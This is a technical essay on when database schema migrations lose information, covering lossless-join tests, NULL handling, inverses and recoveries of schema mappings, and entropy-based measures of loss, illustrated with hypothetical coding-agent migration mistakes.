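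The chase always stops, because it never introduces new letters and each change removes one. The textbook chapter *Project-Join Mappings, Tableaux, and the Chase* proves that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. According to the chapter, a simple implementation takes time at most proportional to k · p · m² for k columns, m narrow tables and dependencies of total length p. This is at most cubic in the combined size of the starting table and the dependencies, and there are faster methods. The running time doesn't depend on the number of rows in the database.

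Join dependencies make the chase much slower, because they add rows instead of merging letters. With m tables and k columns, the chase can produce up to m^k rows, which is 81 for the desk example but about 95 trillion for five narrow tables and 20 columns. Better programming probably can't fix this in general, since the problem is NP-hard, and for some wider classes of dependency no algorithm can always give the answer. A checker for ordinary migrations could avoid most of this by using only functional dependencies. It would sometimes report a safe split as lossy, but it would never pass a lossy one as long as the dependencies were true.

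### Merging tables

Merging two tables can lose information too, but here the danger is missing rows. Suppose an agent replaces the customers and orders tables from the first section's shop with a single table, their inner join, which keeps only the combinations of rows that match. A customer who has never ordered anything has no match and disappears. All four of the shop's customers have an order, so the merge would drop nobody today. But the rule is still lossy, because the schema permits a fifth customer without orders, and the merged table would be the same whether or not that customer existed.

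*Functional dependencies with null markers* (2014) calls a join lossless when projecting the result gives back both original tables. This requires every row in each table to have a partner in the other. A foreign key from orders to customers guarantees a partner for every order but not for every customer, so an inner join can drop customers who have no orders. To keep them, the migration can use an outer join, which keeps rows without a partner and fills the missing columns with NULL. Every real order has an id, so a NULL order id would mark a customer without orders.

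A merge can repeat data without losing information. A customer with three orders appears three times in the merged table, and projecting onto the customer columns reduces the copies to one. But the repetition can make totals wrong. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives the example of Jane, who placed one $1,000 order containing a laptop and a phone. Joining orders to their items produces two rows for this order, so adding up the amounts gives $2,000. A checker that compared totals before and after a merge could therefore report damage when nothing was lost. If a migration stored the new total, however, it would be recording a false one.

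### NULLs and duplicate rows

SQL tables differ slightly from the tables in the theory. SQL treats a comparison with NULL as neither true nor false, and Aref and colleagues point out that this result counts as false in a join condition but as true in a constraint. So an order whose customer_id is NULL satisfies the foreign key but drops out of the inner join. The foreign key guarantees that the join keeps every order only if the schema also bans NULL in that column.

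NULLs can also make a split lossy. *SQL Schema Design* (Köhler and Link, 2016) gives the example of a table of purchases with the dependency item, catalog → price. Under the older definition, which the paper calls a "possible" dependency, the rule applies only to rows where item and catalog are both known. Two purchases of the same item with a NULL catalog can then have different prices, and splitting the prices into a separate table loses the record of which purchase had which price. The paper proposes a stricter "certain" dependency, in which a NULL on the left side counts as agreeing with any value. If this dependency holds, the split is lossless, provided that the join matches NULL with NULL.

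The stricter rule is hard to satisfy for a one-column dependency such as product → depot, because a single order with a NULL product would force every order to have the same depot. *Functional dependencies with null markers* gives a milder condition that treats NULL like any other value in both the dependency and the join. The proof of Heath's theorem then works unchanged. In PostgreSQL, a join can compare values this way with `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM`. A Down migration that used the ordinary `=` would drop every order with a NULL product even if the split had lost nothing, so a round trip can fail because the proposed inverse is wrong.

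Developers sometimes split tables to get rid of NULLs. They might move the shop's phone numbers into a separate table, with no row for a customer who has no number. An outer join on the customer's id restores the original table, but an inner join would drop Mary Ann Lee, whose number is NULL. *No More Nulls!* (2023) notes that such a split needs at least one column that never contains NULL. If there is none, Aref and colleagues first add an identifier to each row.

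If the original table contains duplicate rows, joining the narrow tables can return too few or too many rows. Köhler and Link show that a table consisting of identical rows satisfies every functional dependency but has no key. Suppose Ann bought two lamps and the table records this only by repeating the row (Ann, lamp, Oslo). If the migration removes duplicates from both narrow tables, the join returns one row. If it keeps both copies in each table, the join returns four. To get two, the migration has to keep both copies in the customer-product table but only one in the product-warehouse table. Declaring a key on the original table avoids the problem by preventing duplicates.

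### When the dependency is missing or false

All these tests take the dependencies as given. A checker that uses only the declared ones will flag some harmless splits (see the first section). When a two-way split fails the test, the checker can report the missing dependency, which is that the shared columns determine one side. For the shop's orders table, the question is whether each product has only one depot.

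A query can look for exceptions in today's data:

`SELECT product FROM orders GROUP BY product HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT depot) > 1`

On the shop's four orders, the query returns "lamp", so the dependency is false. An empty result would be weaker evidence. SQL leaves NULLs out of this count, so the query would miss a product with one order from Lyon and another with no recorded depot. A dependency can also hold today by accident, as with the shop's only chair.

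Suppose an agent wrongly assumes product → warehouse for Ann and Bo's table, and so concludes from Heath's theorem that a lossy split is lossless. What happens next depends on how the agent writes the migration. If it copies the distinct pairs of product and warehouse into a new table without a key, the join returns the two spurious rows. If it makes product the primary key of the new table, as the assumed dependency would justify, PostgreSQL rejects the second lamp row. This is the better outcome, because the migration can stop before it drops the old column.

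The agent could avoid the error by adding `ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING`, which makes PostgreSQL skip any row that would violate the key. The new table would then contain only one warehouse for lamps, say Oslo. The join would return two rows, the same number as the original table, so a check that only counted rows would miss that Bo's lamp now came from Oslo instead of Riga.

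## When does a schema mapping have an exact inverse?

The tests for lossless joins apply when a migration splits one table into parts. Migrations also copy, merge and rearrange several tables at once, and database theorists describe such changes with schema mappings. A schema mapping is a set of rules about which contents of the new schema are acceptable given the contents of the old one. Unlike a program, it usually allows more than one result, so it isn't obvious what undoing it would mean.

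### Rules and their solutions

Arenas (2016) uses a table Worker(name, salary), with rows for Ron, John and Paul, and a new table Emp(name, dept). The new table has no column for salaries, and the old one has no departments. A sensible rule for moving the data is

Worker(n, s) → ∃d Emp(n, d)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so every worker n must appear in Emp with some department d. This SQL statement carries out the rule:

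`INSERT INTO emp (name, dept) SELECT name, NULL FROM worker`

Theorists call such a rule a source-to-target tuple-generating dependency, or st-tgd ("tuple" is their word for a row). The general form is

φ(x, y) → ∃z ψ(x, z)

Here φ is a list of rows that may exist in the source, and ψ is a list of rows that must then exist in the target. The values x move to the target, the values y stay behind, and the values z are new. For example, a patent by Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2011), *Quasi-Inverses of Schema Mappings*, contains this rule about a different set of employee tables:

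Emp(s, n, a) ∧ WorkedOn(s, p, d) → ∃E ∃F (TEmp(E, s, n) ∧ EmpProjSummary(E, p, d, F))

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rule matches employees with their projects by social security number s, and creates an employee id E that links the two new tables. It also adds a placeholder F for an evaluation that nobody has supplied yet. The address a appears only on the left, so it isn't copied. The rule also doesn't copy employees who have worked on no project, because they don't match the left side.

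A solution for a source instance I is a target instance that satisfies all the rules, and Sol(I) is the set of all solutions for I. The rule about Ron, John and Paul has many:

| Contents of Emp | Solution? |
|---|---|
| Ron ?, John ?, Paul ? | yes |
| Ron Sales, John Sales, Paul Legal | yes |
| Ron Sales, John Sales, Paul Legal, Maria Sales | yes |
| Ron Sales, John Sales | no, because Paul is missing |

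The question marks are nulls. In the theory, unlike in SQL, each null has a label, so two rows can share the same unknown value.

Maria is in the third solution, although no source row mentions her, because the rules only require certain rows to exist and never forbid others. This makes sense if several sources feed the same target. Fagin and his coauthors (2005) point out that a mapping can also have no solution for some source. This can happen when the target has its own constraints, for instance if the rules require two rows with the same key. When there are many solutions, the usual choice is the most general one, which ten Cate, Chiticariu and colleagues call a universal solution. For the workers, it is the solution with three unknown departments.

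### What would it mean to undo a mapping?

The composition M ∘ M' applies a mapping M and then a reverse mapping M'. It leads from I to K if there is some J such that J is a solution for I under M and K is a solution for J under M'. If M' is an exact inverse, the composition ought to lead from I only back to I, but st-tgds can't achieve this even for plain copying. Suppose M copies a table of ids and M' copies it back. If we start from {1}, the first copy may contain an extra id, giving {1, 5}, and the second may add another, giving {1, 5, 8}. The composition therefore leads from {1} to every set of ids that contains 1.

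Using a different reverse mapping M' wouldn't help. Removing a row from the source only removes requirements, so every solution for {1, 2} is also a solution for {1}. If M' can map one of those solutions back to {1, 2}, then the composition can also map {1} to {1, 2}.

Ronald Fagin's *Inverting schema mappings* (2006) redefines the identity mapping so that it links each instance I to every superset K (I ⊆ K). A Fagin-inverse of M is a mapping M' for which M ∘ M' equals this identity.

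The supersets correspond to a useful guarantee. If a team migrates a table, the application adds rows to the new schema for a week, and someone then applies a Fagin-inverse, all the original rows come back, possibly along with others. The guarantee doesn't apply if the application changed or deleted migrated rows during that week.

### Mappings with two inverses, and with none

Arenas and colleagues give a mapping that copies one table into two:

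S(x) → U(x)
S(x) → V(x)

Both U(x) → S(x) and V(x) → S(x) are Fagin-inverses, and they return the same rows immediately after the migration. If the application later writes new ids only to U, the rule that reads V will miss them, so whoever writes a Down migration has to know which copy the application keeps up to date.

A mapping can have an inverse even though an obvious reverse rule is wrong. Pérez (2010), in *The Inverse*, gives an example that we can read as a story about customers. Let R hold active customers and P archived ones. The mapping copies both into a contacts table T, and also copies the active customers into S and the archived ones into U:

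R(x) → T(x) ∧ S(x)
P(x) → T(x) ∧ U(x)

The rules S(x) → R(x) and U(x) → P(x) together form a Fagin-inverse. If an agent instead rebuilt the active customers from the contacts table, with T(x) → R(x), it would reactivate every archived customer.

By contrast, the rule S(x, y) → T(x), which drops a column, has no Fagin-inverse, because the instances {S(1, 2)} and {S(1, 3)} both require only T(1) in the target. A mapping that merges two tables into one, with R(x) → S(x) and P(x) → S(x), has no Fagin-inverse either, because {R(1)} and {P(1)} both require only S(1).

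According to the patent by Fagin and colleagues, most mappings in practice have no exact inverse, because they filter out some of the data or merge sources without recording where each row came from. The patent gives no figures for this, and it was written to promote a weaker kind of inverse, the quasi-inverse. But filtering and merging are common in migrations, and they are also lossy by the plain definition unless a constraint makes up for the missing data.

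### Two tests for an inverse

Fagin's first test is the unique-solutions property. A mapping has it if, for all source instances I1 and I2,

Sol(I1) = Sol(I2) implies I1 = I2.

This is the definition of lossless, with the set of solutions in place of the result. Every mapping with a Fagin-inverse has this property. To see why, suppose I1 and I2 have the same solutions. The composition leads from I1 back to I1 through some solution J. Since J is also a solution for I2, the composition also leads from I2 to I1, so I2 ⊆ I1. Swapping the two instances gives I1 ⊆ I2, so they are equal.

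The argument that I2 ⊆ I1 used only half of the assumption, namely that every solution for I1 is also a solution for I2. So a mapping with a Fagin-inverse must pass a stricter test, the subset property:

Sol(I1) ⊆ Sol(I2) implies I2 ⊆ I1.

*Quasi-inverses of schema mappings* (Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2007) proves that a schema mapping specified by st-tgds has a Fagin-inverse if and only if it has the subset property.

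Pérez notes that the unique-solutions property alone is not enough. For an example with st-tgds, suppose a shop has one table of newsletter readers and one of buyers, each containing email addresses, and a mapping with these rules:

readers(x) → contacts(x)
buyers(x) → contacts(x) ∧ customers(x)
readers(x) ∧ buyers(x) → overlap(x)

The target rows required for Ann's address depend on what she is:

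| Ann is | contacts | customers | overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | | | |
| a reader only | Ann | | |
| a buyer only | Ann | Ann | |
| both | Ann | Ann | Ann |

The four cases require different rows, so the mapping has the unique-solutions property, but it fails the subset property. Every solution for "Ann is a buyer only" has her in contacts, so it is also a solution for "Ann is a reader only", but the buyer-only source has no reader row for her. If we find Ann in both contacts and customers, she might be a buyer, or a reader whom someone else has added to customers.

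The last rule in this example reads two source rows at once, and every st-tgd counterexample needs such a rule. *The Structure of Inverses in Schema Mappings* (Fagin and Nash, 2007) gives a short proof that the unique-solutions property is sufficient when each rule reads only one source row. In that case, a target is a solution for I1 ∪ I2 exactly when it is a solution for both I1 and I2. If every solution for I1 is a solution for I2, then I1 ∪ I2 and I1 have the same solutions. By the unique-solutions property they are the same instance, so I2 ⊆ I1, as the subset property requires.

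With more expressive rules, a mapping can have the subset property and still have no inverse. *The Recovery of a Schema Mapping*, by Arenas, Pérez and Riveros, gives an example with three source tables F, G and H. Each x in any of them requires a target row R(x, y1, y2, y3), with y1 ≠ y2 if x comes from F, y1 ≠ y3 if it comes from G, and y2 ≠ y3 if it comes from H. Ordinary st-tgds can't require two invented values to differ. If y1 and y2 differ, y3 must differ from at least one of them. So any solution for {F(1)} is also a solution for {G(1)} or {H(1)}, and a reverse mapping that led from it back to {F(1)} would sometimes be wrong. The mapping still has the subset property, because some solutions for {F(1)} aren't solutions for {G(1)} and others aren't solutions for {H(1)}. Since the subset property implies the unique-solutions property, neither property guarantees an inverse for these rules.

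### When every value survives but the pairing is lost

Fagin and Nash also report that a mapping with a Fagin-inverse must carry every value in the source over to the target. It would be convenient if the reverse were true, since a program can easily check for missing values. This rule from Pérez shows that it isn't:

R(x, y) → S(x) ∧ T(y)

The instances {R(1, 2), R(3, 4)} and {R(1, 4), R(3, 2)} both require S to contain 1 and 3, and T to contain 2 and 4. They have the same solutions, so the rule has no Fagin-inverse. All four numbers are still in S and T, but nobody can tell from them whether 1 was paired with 2 or with 4.

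If a program writes only the required rows, seven different source tables produce the same S and T, including tables with three or four rows, such as {R(1, 2), R(1, 4), R(3, 2)}. In the terms of the previous section, this is a split in which the narrow tables share no column, so their natural join pairs every x with every y.

A coding agent could easily make this mistake while tidying a schema. Suppose the shop records which discount code it sent to which customer:

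| email | code |
|---|---|
| lee@example.org | K7 |
| omar@example.org | M2 |

Someone asks the agent to separate personal data from marketing data, so that the shop can delete email addresses on request. The agent writes this migration:

`CREATE TABLE recipients AS SELECT DISTINCT email FROM sent_codes;`
`CREATE TABLE codes AS SELECT DISTINCT code FROM sent_codes;`
`DROP TABLE sent_codes;`

The shop can no longer tell who received K7. If it had sent 100 different codes to 100 customers, one each, there would be 100! ways to pair them up again, a number with 158 digits. A reviewer might still approve the change. The new tables look cleaner than the old one because each describes one kind of thing, and a reviewer worried about the DROP would see that both columns have been copied. The usual sanity checks would also pass, since each new table has as many rows as the old one and the same set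 of values as the column it came from.

The agent needed to keep a link between the tables, like the invented employee id in the patent's rule. With such a link, the mapping becomes

R(x, y) → ∃z (S(z, x) ∧ T(z, y))

and S(z, x) ∧ T(z, y) → R(x, y) is a Fagin-inverse. To check for this kind of loss, a program has to compare combinations of values, because comparing the columns one at a time will always miss it.

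### How a migration differs from a mapping

A real migration is a deterministic program. If its target tables start empty, they end up containing only the rows it writes, so Emp would not contain an unexplained row for Maria. Arenas and colleagues describe an alternative reading of the rules, the closed-world semantics, that is closer to this behaviour. In their example, the source records that Chris takes logic. Under the ordinary reading, the target may also contain an enrolment in algebra by some other student. The closed-world semantics excludes that row because nothing in the source justifies it.

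Fagin's definition oddly excludes the exact reverse of an exact copy. Arenas, Pérez and Riveros consider the rule P(x) ↔ R(x), under which R contains exactly the rows of P. Copying R back to P under the same rule returns the original. But this reverse mapping is not a Fagin-inverse, because the round trip relates each instance only to itself, and the definition requires it to relate each instance to all its supersets too.

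For a program, the ordinary identity works, and the test for an exact inverse is simply injectivity, as in the first section. The two theories still agree about many migrations. Suppose the rules invent no values and the program writes exactly the rows they require. The solutions for I are then the program's output with any number of extra rows. Two instances have the same solutions exactly when the program gives them the same output, so the unique-solutions property holds exactly when the program is lossless. If, in addition, each rule reads only one source row, the theorem described by Fagin and Nash means that the program is lossless exactly when the mapping has a Fagin-inverse. Outside these conditions the answers can differ in either direction:

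| Migration | Is the program lossless? | Does the mapping have a Fagin-inverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy ids into two tables | yes | yes |
| Drop a column | no | no |
| Separate emails from codes, with no link | no | no |
| Separate them, with a new link id for each row | yes | yes |
| Separate them, with link id 0 in every row | no | yes |
| Sort readers and buyers into contacts, customers and overlap | yes | no |

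Using 0 as the link id for every pair satisfies the rule, which requires some z to exist for each pair but doesn't require different pairs to have different values of z. An agent might add the link column with a default of 0, intending to fill it in later, and then drop the old table. A checker that tested the mapping would approve this migration even though it loses every pairing. Because SQL that implements a lossless mapping can still lose data, a reviewer has to analyse the SQL that will actually run.

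For the readers and buyers, the mapping test raises a false alarm. The buyers are simply the customers, and this query recovers the readers:

`(SELECT email FROM contacts EXCEPT SELECT email FROM customers) UNION SELECT email FROM overlap`

The query counts anyone in contacts who is not in customers as a reader. This is safe as long as the new tables don't change. But suppose Ann, who only reads the newsletter, buys a lamp the week after the migration, and the application adds her to customers but not to overlap. The query will no longer return her as a reader. So the alarm is false for a team that wants to undo the migration immediately, but it is a fair warning for a team that may need to undo it later. An oversight layer could use injectivity to decide whether a migration loses information, and the subset property to decide whether the migration could still be undone after new rows are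 added.

Constraints on the source data can change the answer in both theories. The rule R(x, y, z) → S(x, y) ∧ T(x, z) has no Fagin-inverse if R is unconstrained, but if R obeys the functional dependency x → y, then by Heath's theorem joining S and T recovers R. *Inverting schema mappings* allows for this by defining inverses for a chosen class of source instances, such as those that obey certain dependencies.

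A more serious limitation is that st-tgds can copy values and match equal ones but can't calculate. In their usual form, which contains only variables, they can express only one of the eight changes to the shop in the first section, the split of the orders table. They can't round a balance, join two names or cut off a time zone offset. Those changes have no st-tgd mapping to test, so a checker has to work out from the program itself whether two permitted databases could give the same result.

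## How much can be recovered when there is no exact inverse?

Much of the old data can still be recoverable after a migration that has no exact inverse. If a company drops the salary column from its table of workers, the table still shows who worked there. Database theorists have defined several weaker kinds of inverse for such cases, and these can help people repair a database. But checking whether a weaker inverse exists is a poor test for loss, because nearly every mapping has one.

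### Quasi-inverses

Fagin and colleagues introduced the quasi-inverse in 2007. It ignores differences between source instances that the mapping doesn't preserve. Two instances are equivalent under a mapping M if they have the same solutions. A reverse mapping M' is a quasi-inverse of M if M ∘ M' and Fagin's identity mapping (which links each instance to all its supersets) are equal once we allow either instance in a pair to be replaced by an equivalent one.

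Suppose S lists workers with their salaries, and the rule S(x, y) → T(x) copies only the names. Two versions of S are equivalent if they contain the same names, whatever the salaries. Arenas and colleagues give this quasi-inverse:

T(x) → ∃y S(x, y)

The quasi-inverse brings back every worker, but with an unknown salary. A Down migration that adds an empty salary column does the same. A checker that searched for a quasi-inverse would find this one and approve the change, even though every salary is lost.

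The example is typical. Fagin and colleagues proved that a mapping always has a quasi-inverse if each of its rules reads only one source row. Dropping a column, merging two tables without recording where the rows came from, and separating email addresses from discount codes with no link all meet this condition, and all lose data. The test can also raise a false alarm. The previous section's mapping of readers and buyers has no Fagin-inverse, although the program that carries it out is lossless. No two of the mapping's sources are equivalent, so allowing equivalent sources to be swapped changes nothing, and the mapping has no quasi-inverse either.

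A quasi-inverse can even restore false data. For the separated emails and codes, R(x, y) → S(x) ∧ T(y), one quasi-inverse is

S(x) ∧ T(y) → R(x, y)

This rule pairs every address with every code. It qualifies because the resulting table contains the same addresses and codes as the original, which makes the two equivalent. If the shop had sent a different code to each of 100 customers, the restored table would have 10,000 rows, and 9,900 of them would be false.

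### Recoveries

A recovery, by contrast, may allow many possible originals, but it never rules out the actual one. M' is a recovery of M if M ∘ M' can lead from every source instance I back to I. The rule that pairs every address with every code fails this test because it requires rows that the original didn't contain.

Arenas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shuttle bus. A company's database records where employees work, where they live and who drives to work. A mapping copies an employee's name to a shuttle list if the two places differ and the employee doesn't drive. Here are four reverse rules for a name on the list:

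| What the rule says about the employee | Is it a recovery? |
|---|---|
| Works somewhere and lives somewhere | yes |
| Works and lives in different places | yes |
| Works and lives in different places, and doesn't drive | yes, the maximum recovery |
| Works and lives in the same place | no |

One recovery is at least as informative as another if every source instance its round trip allows is also allowed by the other's. A maximum recovery is at least as informative as every other recovery.

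Some mappings have a maximum recovery but no quasi-inverse. The standard example is

E(x, z) ∧ E(z, y) → F(x, y) ∧ M(z)

We can read E as a table of direct flights. The mapping records in F which cities a traveller can connect between with one change, and in M where people change planes. These two sets of flights form a witness pair:

| | Direct flights (E) | Connections (F) | Stopovers (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
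| instance I | Oslo–Paris, Paris–Rome, Bonn–Milan, Milan–Nice | Oslo–Rome, Bonn–Nice | Paris, Milan |
| instance J | Oslo–Milan, Milan–Rome, Bonn–Paris, Paris–Nice | Oslo–Rome, Bonn–Nice | Paris, Milan |

The maximum recovery that Arenas and colleagues give has two rules. One turns each connection back into two flights through an unknown city:

F(x, y) → ∃u (E(x, u) ∧ E(u, y))

The other gives each stopover a flight in from an unknown city and a flight out to another:

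M(z) → ∃a ∃b (E(a, z) ∧ E(z, b))

There was a route from Oslo to Rome through some city, and passengers could change planes in Paris, but the rules leave open whether Paris was the connecting city on that route. A program that followed the rules literally would write eight flights with six unknown cities in place of the original four flights. It would not recover a flight with no onward connection, such as Lima–Quito.

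Every mapping made of st-tgds has a maximum recovery, so its existence is no evidence that a migration is safe. Even a mapping with no rules, which copies nothing, has one: the reverse mapping that allows any source whatsoever. What matters is how far the round trip falls short of the identity. Arenas, Pérez and colleagues (2010), in *Foundations of Schema Mapping Management*, describe the round trip exactly. If M* is a maximum recovery of M, then M ∘ M* leads from I to K whenever

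Sol(K) ⊆ Sol(I).

Fagin's identity leads from I to K only if I ⊆ K. If the round trip leads from I to K but I ⊈ K, the recovery is uncertain for that pair. In the salary example, the round trip leads from {S(1, 2)} to {S(1, 3)}. Such pairs exist exactly when the mapping fails the subset property from the previous section, so checking the round trip gives the same result as testing for that property, but it also shows which facts are in doubt.

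The maximum recovery is simpler for a program that always turns the same input into the same output, because it consists of all the permitted originals that could have produced the result. When the shop's plan column reads B, A, B, A, there are 36 such originals. If every result has only one, the program is lossless. This recovery can be more precise than the one for the corresponding mapping. If Oslo–Rome were the only connection and Paris the only stopover, we could be sure that the Oslo passengers changed in Paris, since the program would have recorded any other stopover. The mapping's recovery would not let us conclude this, because a mapping allows target rows that don't come from anything in the source.

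### Computing a reverse mapping

Suppose an agent merges two tables of new customers. A(x, y) records that customer x referred customer y, and B(x) records that x signed up without a referral. The agent stores both in one table P, and enters people without a referral as having referred themselves:

A(x, y) → P(x, y)
B(x) → P(x, x)

The algorithm of Arenas and colleagues takes the right side of each rule and works out every way in which the source could have required it. Here it produces

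P(x, y) → A(x, y) ∨ (B(x) ∧ x = y)

If the two customers in a row differ, the row was a referral. If they are the same, it was either a sign-up without a referral or a recorded self-referral. A constraint against self-referrals would rule out the second possibility and make the merge lossless.

The algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the rules, though a simpler version takes only quadratic time when the rules create no new values. Some of that time is unavoidable, because for some mappings every maximum recovery in this rule language is exponentially long. *The language of plain SO-tgds* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids this length by using a richer language, whose rules are shorter but harder to use. These rules can refer to unknown functions, for example "some function f gives each employee a manager".

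A checker can't use any of this to determine whether the migration was safe. The exponential algorithm returns an exact inverse when one exists, but it doesn't indicate whether its output is exact. Also, even when each migration in a sequence has a maximum recovery, the whole sequence treated as a single mapping may not have one.

### When the old tables contain NULLs

Most of these results assume that the source contains no NULLs. But reverse mappings can produce NULLs, as with the unknown salaries, so the assumption may be false the second time someone runs the migration. If the source may contain NULLs and we treat them as ordinary values, some rules have no maximum recovery, such as S(x, y) → ∃z (T(x, z) ∧ T(z, y)).

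*Reverse Data Exchange* solves this by treating a NULL as a placeholder that any value could replace. Its extended inverses and extended recoveries compare instances by whether one becomes part of the other when its NULLs are filled in. Under this reading, every st-tgd mapping again has a best reverse mapping, called the maximum extended recovery.

This reading suits a NULL that means "unknown", but it makes the comparison more lenient. If a round trip turned a customer's NULL phone number into 555-0100, the comparison would not flag the change, because the new row is one way of filling in the old one. In the first section's shop, a NULL phone means that nobody asked for a number, so the change would replace that fact with a false number.

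### Inverses for particular queries

The "or" in the referral rule is a practical obstacle, because a program can't insert "a referral or a sign-up" into ordinary tables. In *Query Language based Inverses of Schema Mappings*, Arenas, Pérez and colleagues say such obstacles are why few systems implement inverses. They suggest settling for a reverse mapping that recovers only what a chosen class of queries can retrieve.

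The certain answers to a query are those it gives on every instance the round trip allows. For a class C of queries, M' is a C-recovery of M if, for every query Q in C and every source instance I, the certain answers to Q after the round trip are also answers to Q on I. A C-maximum recovery returns as many certain answers as any C-recovery can. M' "fully recovers" Q if the certain answers equal the answers to Q on I for every I.

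The most useful choice for C is the class of conjunctive queries, which look for combinations of matching rows and use no "or" or "not". A 2009 paper by Arenas and colleagues that shares a title with Fagin's, *Inverting schema mappings*, gives an algorithm for this case. It first splits the referral rule in two:

P(x, y) ∧ x ≠ y → A(x, y)
P(x, x) → A(x, x) ∨ B(x)

It then replaces each "or" with whatever the alternatives have in common. For example, if the alternatives were "x placed an order and returned it" and "x placed an order and complained", it would keep "x placed an order". Here the alternatives concern different tables and have nothing in common, so it drops the second rule and keeps the first, which ordinary software can run.

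Every st-tgd mapping has an inverse of this kind, which is the best possible for conjunctive queries but may be a bad way to rebuild a database. An agent that used the one here as a Down migration would restore the referrals and leave out everyone who signed up without a referral, even though their names are still in P. The fuller recovery would at least record that each of them had been in one table or the other.

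### Comparing two migrations

A reviewer may also want to know whether one proposed migration loses more than another. *Foundations of Schema Mapping Management* offers an ordering for this. A mapping M2 transfers at least as much information as M1 if there is a mapping N such that

M1 = M2 ∘ N.

M2 transfers at least as much information as M1 if we can get whatever M1 delivers by applying M2 and then some mapping N. For a table S(x, y), copying both columns in reverse order transfers more than copying only x. Copying only x and copying only y are incomparable, because we can't work out either column from the other. For mappings made of st-tgds, Arenas and colleagues prove that M2 transfers at least as much as M1 exactly when we can also answer from the target under M2 every query that we can answer from the target under M1.

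For programs, the ordering depends on whether we could compute one result from the other. Rounding the shop's balances to whole units and rounding them to two decimals are incomparable, even though whole units are coarser, because we can't always compute either result from the other. For example, balances of 0.499 and 0.500 both become 0.50 at two decimals, while rounding to whole units gives 0 and 1.

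Many alternatives are incomparable in this sense. The shop's migration reduces the plan codes A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3 to their letters, while another agent might keep only the digits. We can't always recover the digit from the letter or the letter from the digit, so neither result ranks above the other in the ordering.

### Counting the lost bits

Information theory can compare any two changes, because it reduces each loss to a number. The entropy of an uncertain value X, in bits, is

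H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value x. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty about one value that remains when we know another. With the definition in *Query Optimization and Evaluation via Information Theory* (2026), the loss from a migration is

H(original | result) = H(original, result) − H(result).

The original determines the result, so H(original, result) equals H(original). The loss is zero exactly when no two originals with positive probability give the same result.

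If the five plan codes are equally likely, the original has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits per row. After the merge, A has probability 2/5 and B has 3/5, which gives 0.97 bits. The loss is about 1.35 bits per row. We get the same number by averaging over the groups:

(2/5) · log₂ 2 + (3/5) · log₂ 3 ≈ 1.35.

Keeping only the digits would lose 0.8 bits per row, since B3 would remain identifiable and each of the other two digits would stand for two codes. By this measure, the second agent's migration is better.

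The result depends on the probabilities, which someone has to estimate. Suppose A1 and A2 each account for 20% of customers, B1 for 58%, and B2 and B3 for 1% each. Merging by letter then loses only 0.55 bits per row, because most customers with a B are on B1. But a repair program that guessed B1 for every B would be wrong about every customer on B2 or B3, even though it would be right about almost all customers with a B.

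### Bits and spurious rows

For split tables, one measure needs no estimated probabilities, because it treats each row of the current table as equally likely. If we split a table into columns X, Y and columns X, Z, the measure is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; Z | X) = H(XY) + H(XZ) − H(XYZ) − H(X).

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about Z when X is already known. Splitting a table into one with columns X and Y and another with columns X and Z loses this information, and the measure is zero exactly when joining the two tables restores the original.

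Kenig and Weinberger (2022), in *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies*, relate this measure to the number of spurious rows. Let ρ be the number of spurious rows divided by the number of original rows. They prove that

I(Y; Z | X) ≤ log₂(1 + ρ),

so ρ is at least 2^I − 1. Here is the bound for four splits, three of which come from earlier sections:

| Split | Original rows | Rows after rejoining | log₂(1 + ρ) | Information lost (I) |
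|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's and Bo's lamps, on product | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The shop's orders, on product | 4 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 100 customers with one code each, no link | 100 | 10,000 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| A welcome code and a tester, no link | 200 | 10,201 | 5.67 | 1 |

In the last case, 100 customers all received the same welcome code, and a test account received 100 other codes. Separating addresses from codes loses exactly one bit by this measure, as with the two lamps, but rejoining them creates 10,001 spurious rows instead of two. Kenig and Weinberger point out that no upper bound on spurious rows holds for every table. They prove one that holds with high probability for large random tables, but a shop's records are not random. A checker can therefore treat a high value as a sign of many spurious rows, but a low value doesn't mean there are few.

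### Why bits are a poor guide to harm

Entropy doesn't depend on what the data is used for. Rounding a balance from three decimals to two loses about 3.32 bits if all ten balances that round to the same value are equally likely. Suppose one in a thousand of a shop's customers has refused marketing emails, and an agent overwrites the column that records this. That loses only about 0.011 bits per row, almost 300 times less than the loss from rounding. But the shop may never need the tenths of a cent, while the overwrite could lead it to email people who had told it not to.

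A small loss can also make other data useless. Suppose the shop encrypts its customers' addresses and an agent overwrites the only copy of the 256-bit key. This loses 256 bits, about as much as rounding 77 balances loses, but nobody can read the encrypted addresses anymore, even though they are all still stored.

The opposite problem arises when an agent replaces each email address with a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from the address but hard to reverse. Two addresses almost never have the same hash, so the conditional entropy is close to zero. By the plain definition, the change is lossless if no two permitted addresses share a hash. But the shop can no longer email its customers, and it can recover an address only by guessing it and checking whether the hash matches.

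## How can a checker tell unwanted loss from intended loss?

Developers often lose information on purpose. They delete personal data when a customer asks, strip names from a dataset before sharing it, merge duplicate accounts and expire old logs. Even correcting a typing error is usually lossy. Suppose some rows in the shop's orders table give the depot as "Tuirn", and an agent runs

`UPDATE orders SET depot = 'Turin' WHERE depot = 'Tuirn'`

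After a coding agent corrects a misspelling in some orders, the data no longer shows which orders had it, but probably nobody will care. A checker that flagged every lossy change would flag this correction, and reviewers who see many such alarms will probably start approving them without reading them.

The plain test can give the wrong answer for anonymisation. It would approve hashing customers' email addresses because hashing loses practically no information, even though anyone could still find out who is a customer by guessing addresses.

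### Protecting particular answers

We can tell a checker what matters by listing the queries whose answers must survive. A transformation T determines a query Q if, for all permitted instances I and J,

T(I) = T(J) implies Q(I) = Q(J).

Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010) call this property determinacy in *Views and Queries*. T may turn different databases into the same result only if Q gives the same answer on all of them. If Q returns the whole database, determinacy is the same as losslessness.

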